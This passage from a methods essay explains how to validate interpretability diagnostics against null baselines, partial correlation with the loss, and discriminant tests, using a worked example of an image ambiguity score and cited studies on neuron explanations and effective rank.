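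Deliberately corrupting the data a metric scores can reveal errors that the metric misses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested metrics for descriptions of what activates a neuron. One metric, recall, is the share of activating inputs that a description covers. Removing half the labels that marked inputs as matching a description lowered recall in 96% of cases, but doubling the number of these labels never lowered it. Recall therefore cannot penalise a description for being too broad.

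Many of these tests take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that re-initialising one block of a network, or randomly rotating its activations, needs no retraining and at most one extra pass through the network. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient to validate a diagnostic, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out about the standard randomisation checks. A diagnostic that fails to beat a null may still be valid. In this case, the failure means that the 0.98 is no evidence for the ambiguity score, and the team still has to find out whether the score measures ambiguity.

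### Step 5: Ask what the diagnostic adds to the loss

For this step the team needs the score D, the loss L and an outcome Y for each photograph. It asks 20 new annotators to name the animals and uses their rate of disagreement as Y. The partial correlation between D and Y measures how closely they are related after a straight-line adjustment of both for L:

partial correlation = (r_DY − r_DL × r_LY) / √((1 − r_DL²)(1 − r_LY²))

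Each r is an ordinary correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. The share of the variation in Y that D explains beyond L is

added explained variance = partial correlation² × (1 − r_LY²)

Suppose the loss correlates with human disagreement at 0.60 and the score correlates with it at 0.59. The partial correlation is

(0.59 − 0.98 × 0.60) / √(0.0396 × 0.64) = 0.002 / 0.159 = 0.01

The loss explains 36% of the variation in disagreement, and the score adds about 0.01 percentage points. With 1,000 photographs, the 95% interval for the partial correlation is about −0.05 to 0.07, so even at the upper end the score would add less than half a percentage point. The score contains information about ambiguity, as the 0.59 correlation shows, but the team already had that information in the loss.

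When two predictors are nearly identical, small changes in the correlations can change the partial correlation substantially. If the score's correlation with disagreement were 0.62 instead of 0.59, the partial correlation would be 0.20. The team should therefore use unrounded figures and report an interval.

Noise in the loss can make a useless diagnostic look useful. The loss from one network is noisy because it varies with the random seed. Suppose a score correlates at 0.9 with a photograph's average loss over many networks, this average correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, and the score has no other connection to the outcome. If the team controls for the loss from a single separate network, and 20% of the variance of that loss is noise, the partial correlation will be about 0.35 instead of 0. Adding more photographs only makes this false result more statistically significant. *Statistically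 Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) reports false-positive rates approaching 100% in some large samples with moderately reliable measurements. Averaging the loss over several networks reduces the problem.

A score can also seem to add information when the relationship between the loss and the outcome is curved. For example, the square root of the loss contains no information beyond the loss itself, but adding it can improve a prediction that uses only a straight line in the loss. To guard against this, the team can allow for a curved relationship between the loss and the outcome before adding the score.

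Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, asked a related question with the loss as the outcome. They trained 108 small language models and calculated the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix. This matrix turns the model's last internal state into a score for every word, and its effective rank is roughly the number of directions it uses evenly. Effective rank had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the loss, but only −0.13 after they controlled for all the training settings. Adding it to a prediction based on model size, computing power and amount of training data changed the explained variance by −0.003. The change can be negative because they tested predictions on models left out of the fit, where a useless predictor can increase the error.

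The correlation depended on how they adjusted for model size and training data. With straight-line regression, it was −0.21. With a standard scaling law, a curve that predicts loss from the same two quantities, it was −0.72. They interpret the second figure as a sign that effective rank captures something that size and data do not. But the scaling law may instead have removed little of the effect of size and data, since −0.72 is close to the unadjusted −0.70.

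### Step 6: Test an outcome outside the objective

In the last step, the team tests a prediction that the training objective does not guarantee, and reports the cases where the score gets it wrong. It makes two edited copies of each of 100 clear photographs. In one copy it blends in a second animal, which should confuse people. In the other it gives the animal an unusual colour, which should not. If the score measures ambiguity, it should rise for the blends and stay about the same for the recoloured animals. Suppose these are the results:

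| Photographs | Disagreement among people | Ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 0.20 |
| Blended | 38% | 0.45 |
| Recoloured | 4% | 0.47 |

The score passes the convergent part of the test but fails the discriminant part, because it rises just as much when only the network becomes confused as when people do. Testing it on the blends alone would have made it look valid.

Individual cases where the score and the annotators disagree may show what the score measures. Suppose all 20 annotators agree on the label for 50 of the highest-scoring photographs, and 30 of these are mislabelled in the dataset. The score might then help find labelling mistakes, although the loss would probably work equally well.

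A poor choice of outcome can make a useful diagnostic look uninformative. Kulkarni and colleagues found that neither effective rank nor the original loss reliably predicted performance after further training on code. But when they compressed the models by storing the parameters less precisely, effective rank closely tracked the loss of the smallest models. Some of these had very low effective rank and performed well before compression but much worse after it. The relationship was less consistent in the largest models. A researcher compressing very small models might therefore still want to measure effective rank, even though it adds little to predictions of ordinary performance once the training settings are known.

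Noisy outcomes can also make a good score look bad. If only three annotators had seen each photograph, their disagreement would have been a poor measure of ambiguity, so even a good score would have correlated weakly with it. Before treating a low correlation as failure, the team should estimate how high it could be, for example by comparing the disagreement within two separate groups of annotators.

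### Objections to demanding independence

No validator is fully independent. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "Independence is, of course, a matter of degree," and proposed looking for relative validity, meaning agreement beyond what the shared method would produce. Suppose two methods give a correlation of 0.65 when they measure the same property and 0.40 when they measure different ones. Part of the 0.65 may come from what the methods have in common, but the difference of 0.25 is still evidence that they measure the property. A partly independent validator is therefore worth using if the researcher estimates the overlap. This does not justify using a validator such as the loss in the example, where the null baseline accounts for nearly all the agreement.

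If a property matters for performance, a good diagnostic of it should often correlate with the loss, so a correlation near zero could count against the diagnostic, even though a high one is weak support. Step 5 can also miss a valid diagnostic when the property affects the outcome only by changing the loss. Suppose a perfect diagnostic of such a property correlates with the loss at 0.8, and the loss correlates with the outcome at 0.7. The diagnostic will correlate with the outcome at 0.56, but its partial correlation will be 0, because controlling for the loss removes the only route by which the property has an effect. A researcher who finds a partial correlation near zero should therefore say that the diagnostic adds no predictive information beyond the loss, and use step 6 to find out whether it measures the property.

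*Synthetic ground truth may not transfer to real models.* A diagnostic that works on planted features may fail on real ones, and one that fails on planted features may work on real ones if the artificial data break an assumption that real data satisfy. Failure is usually more informative when the researcher has built the data to suit the diagnostic. The blends and recoloured animals are open to the objection about transfer, since the network never saw such pictures in training. To address it, the team could collect natural photographs of white tigers and other unusual but unmistakable animals, and check whether the score is high for those too. If the artificial and natural tests disagree, the team should report both.

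*A validator that is used repeatedly becomes an optimization target.* Fresh data remove the inflation that comes from picking the best of many versions, but not a bias in the validator itself. If annotators tend to call dark photographs ambiguous, repeated revision will favour scores that detect darkness, and new photographs rated by the same annotators will not reveal the problem. Adding evaluators with the same bias won't reveal it either, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out about panels of language-model judges. The team should therefore count how often it has used each validator and keep one of a different kind for a single final test.

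Some of these steps are practical for everyday research, but the time and computing they require vary widely. Writing down a failure condition takes minutes, whereas Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on powerful graphics processors to compare their benchmarks. They have published the results, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings with much less computing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses rather than test them. This is reasonable as long as researchers present the result as a hypothesis. The team with the ambiguity score could use it straight away to pick photographs for a person to look at, but would need to complete the later steps before publishing it as a measure of ambiguity.
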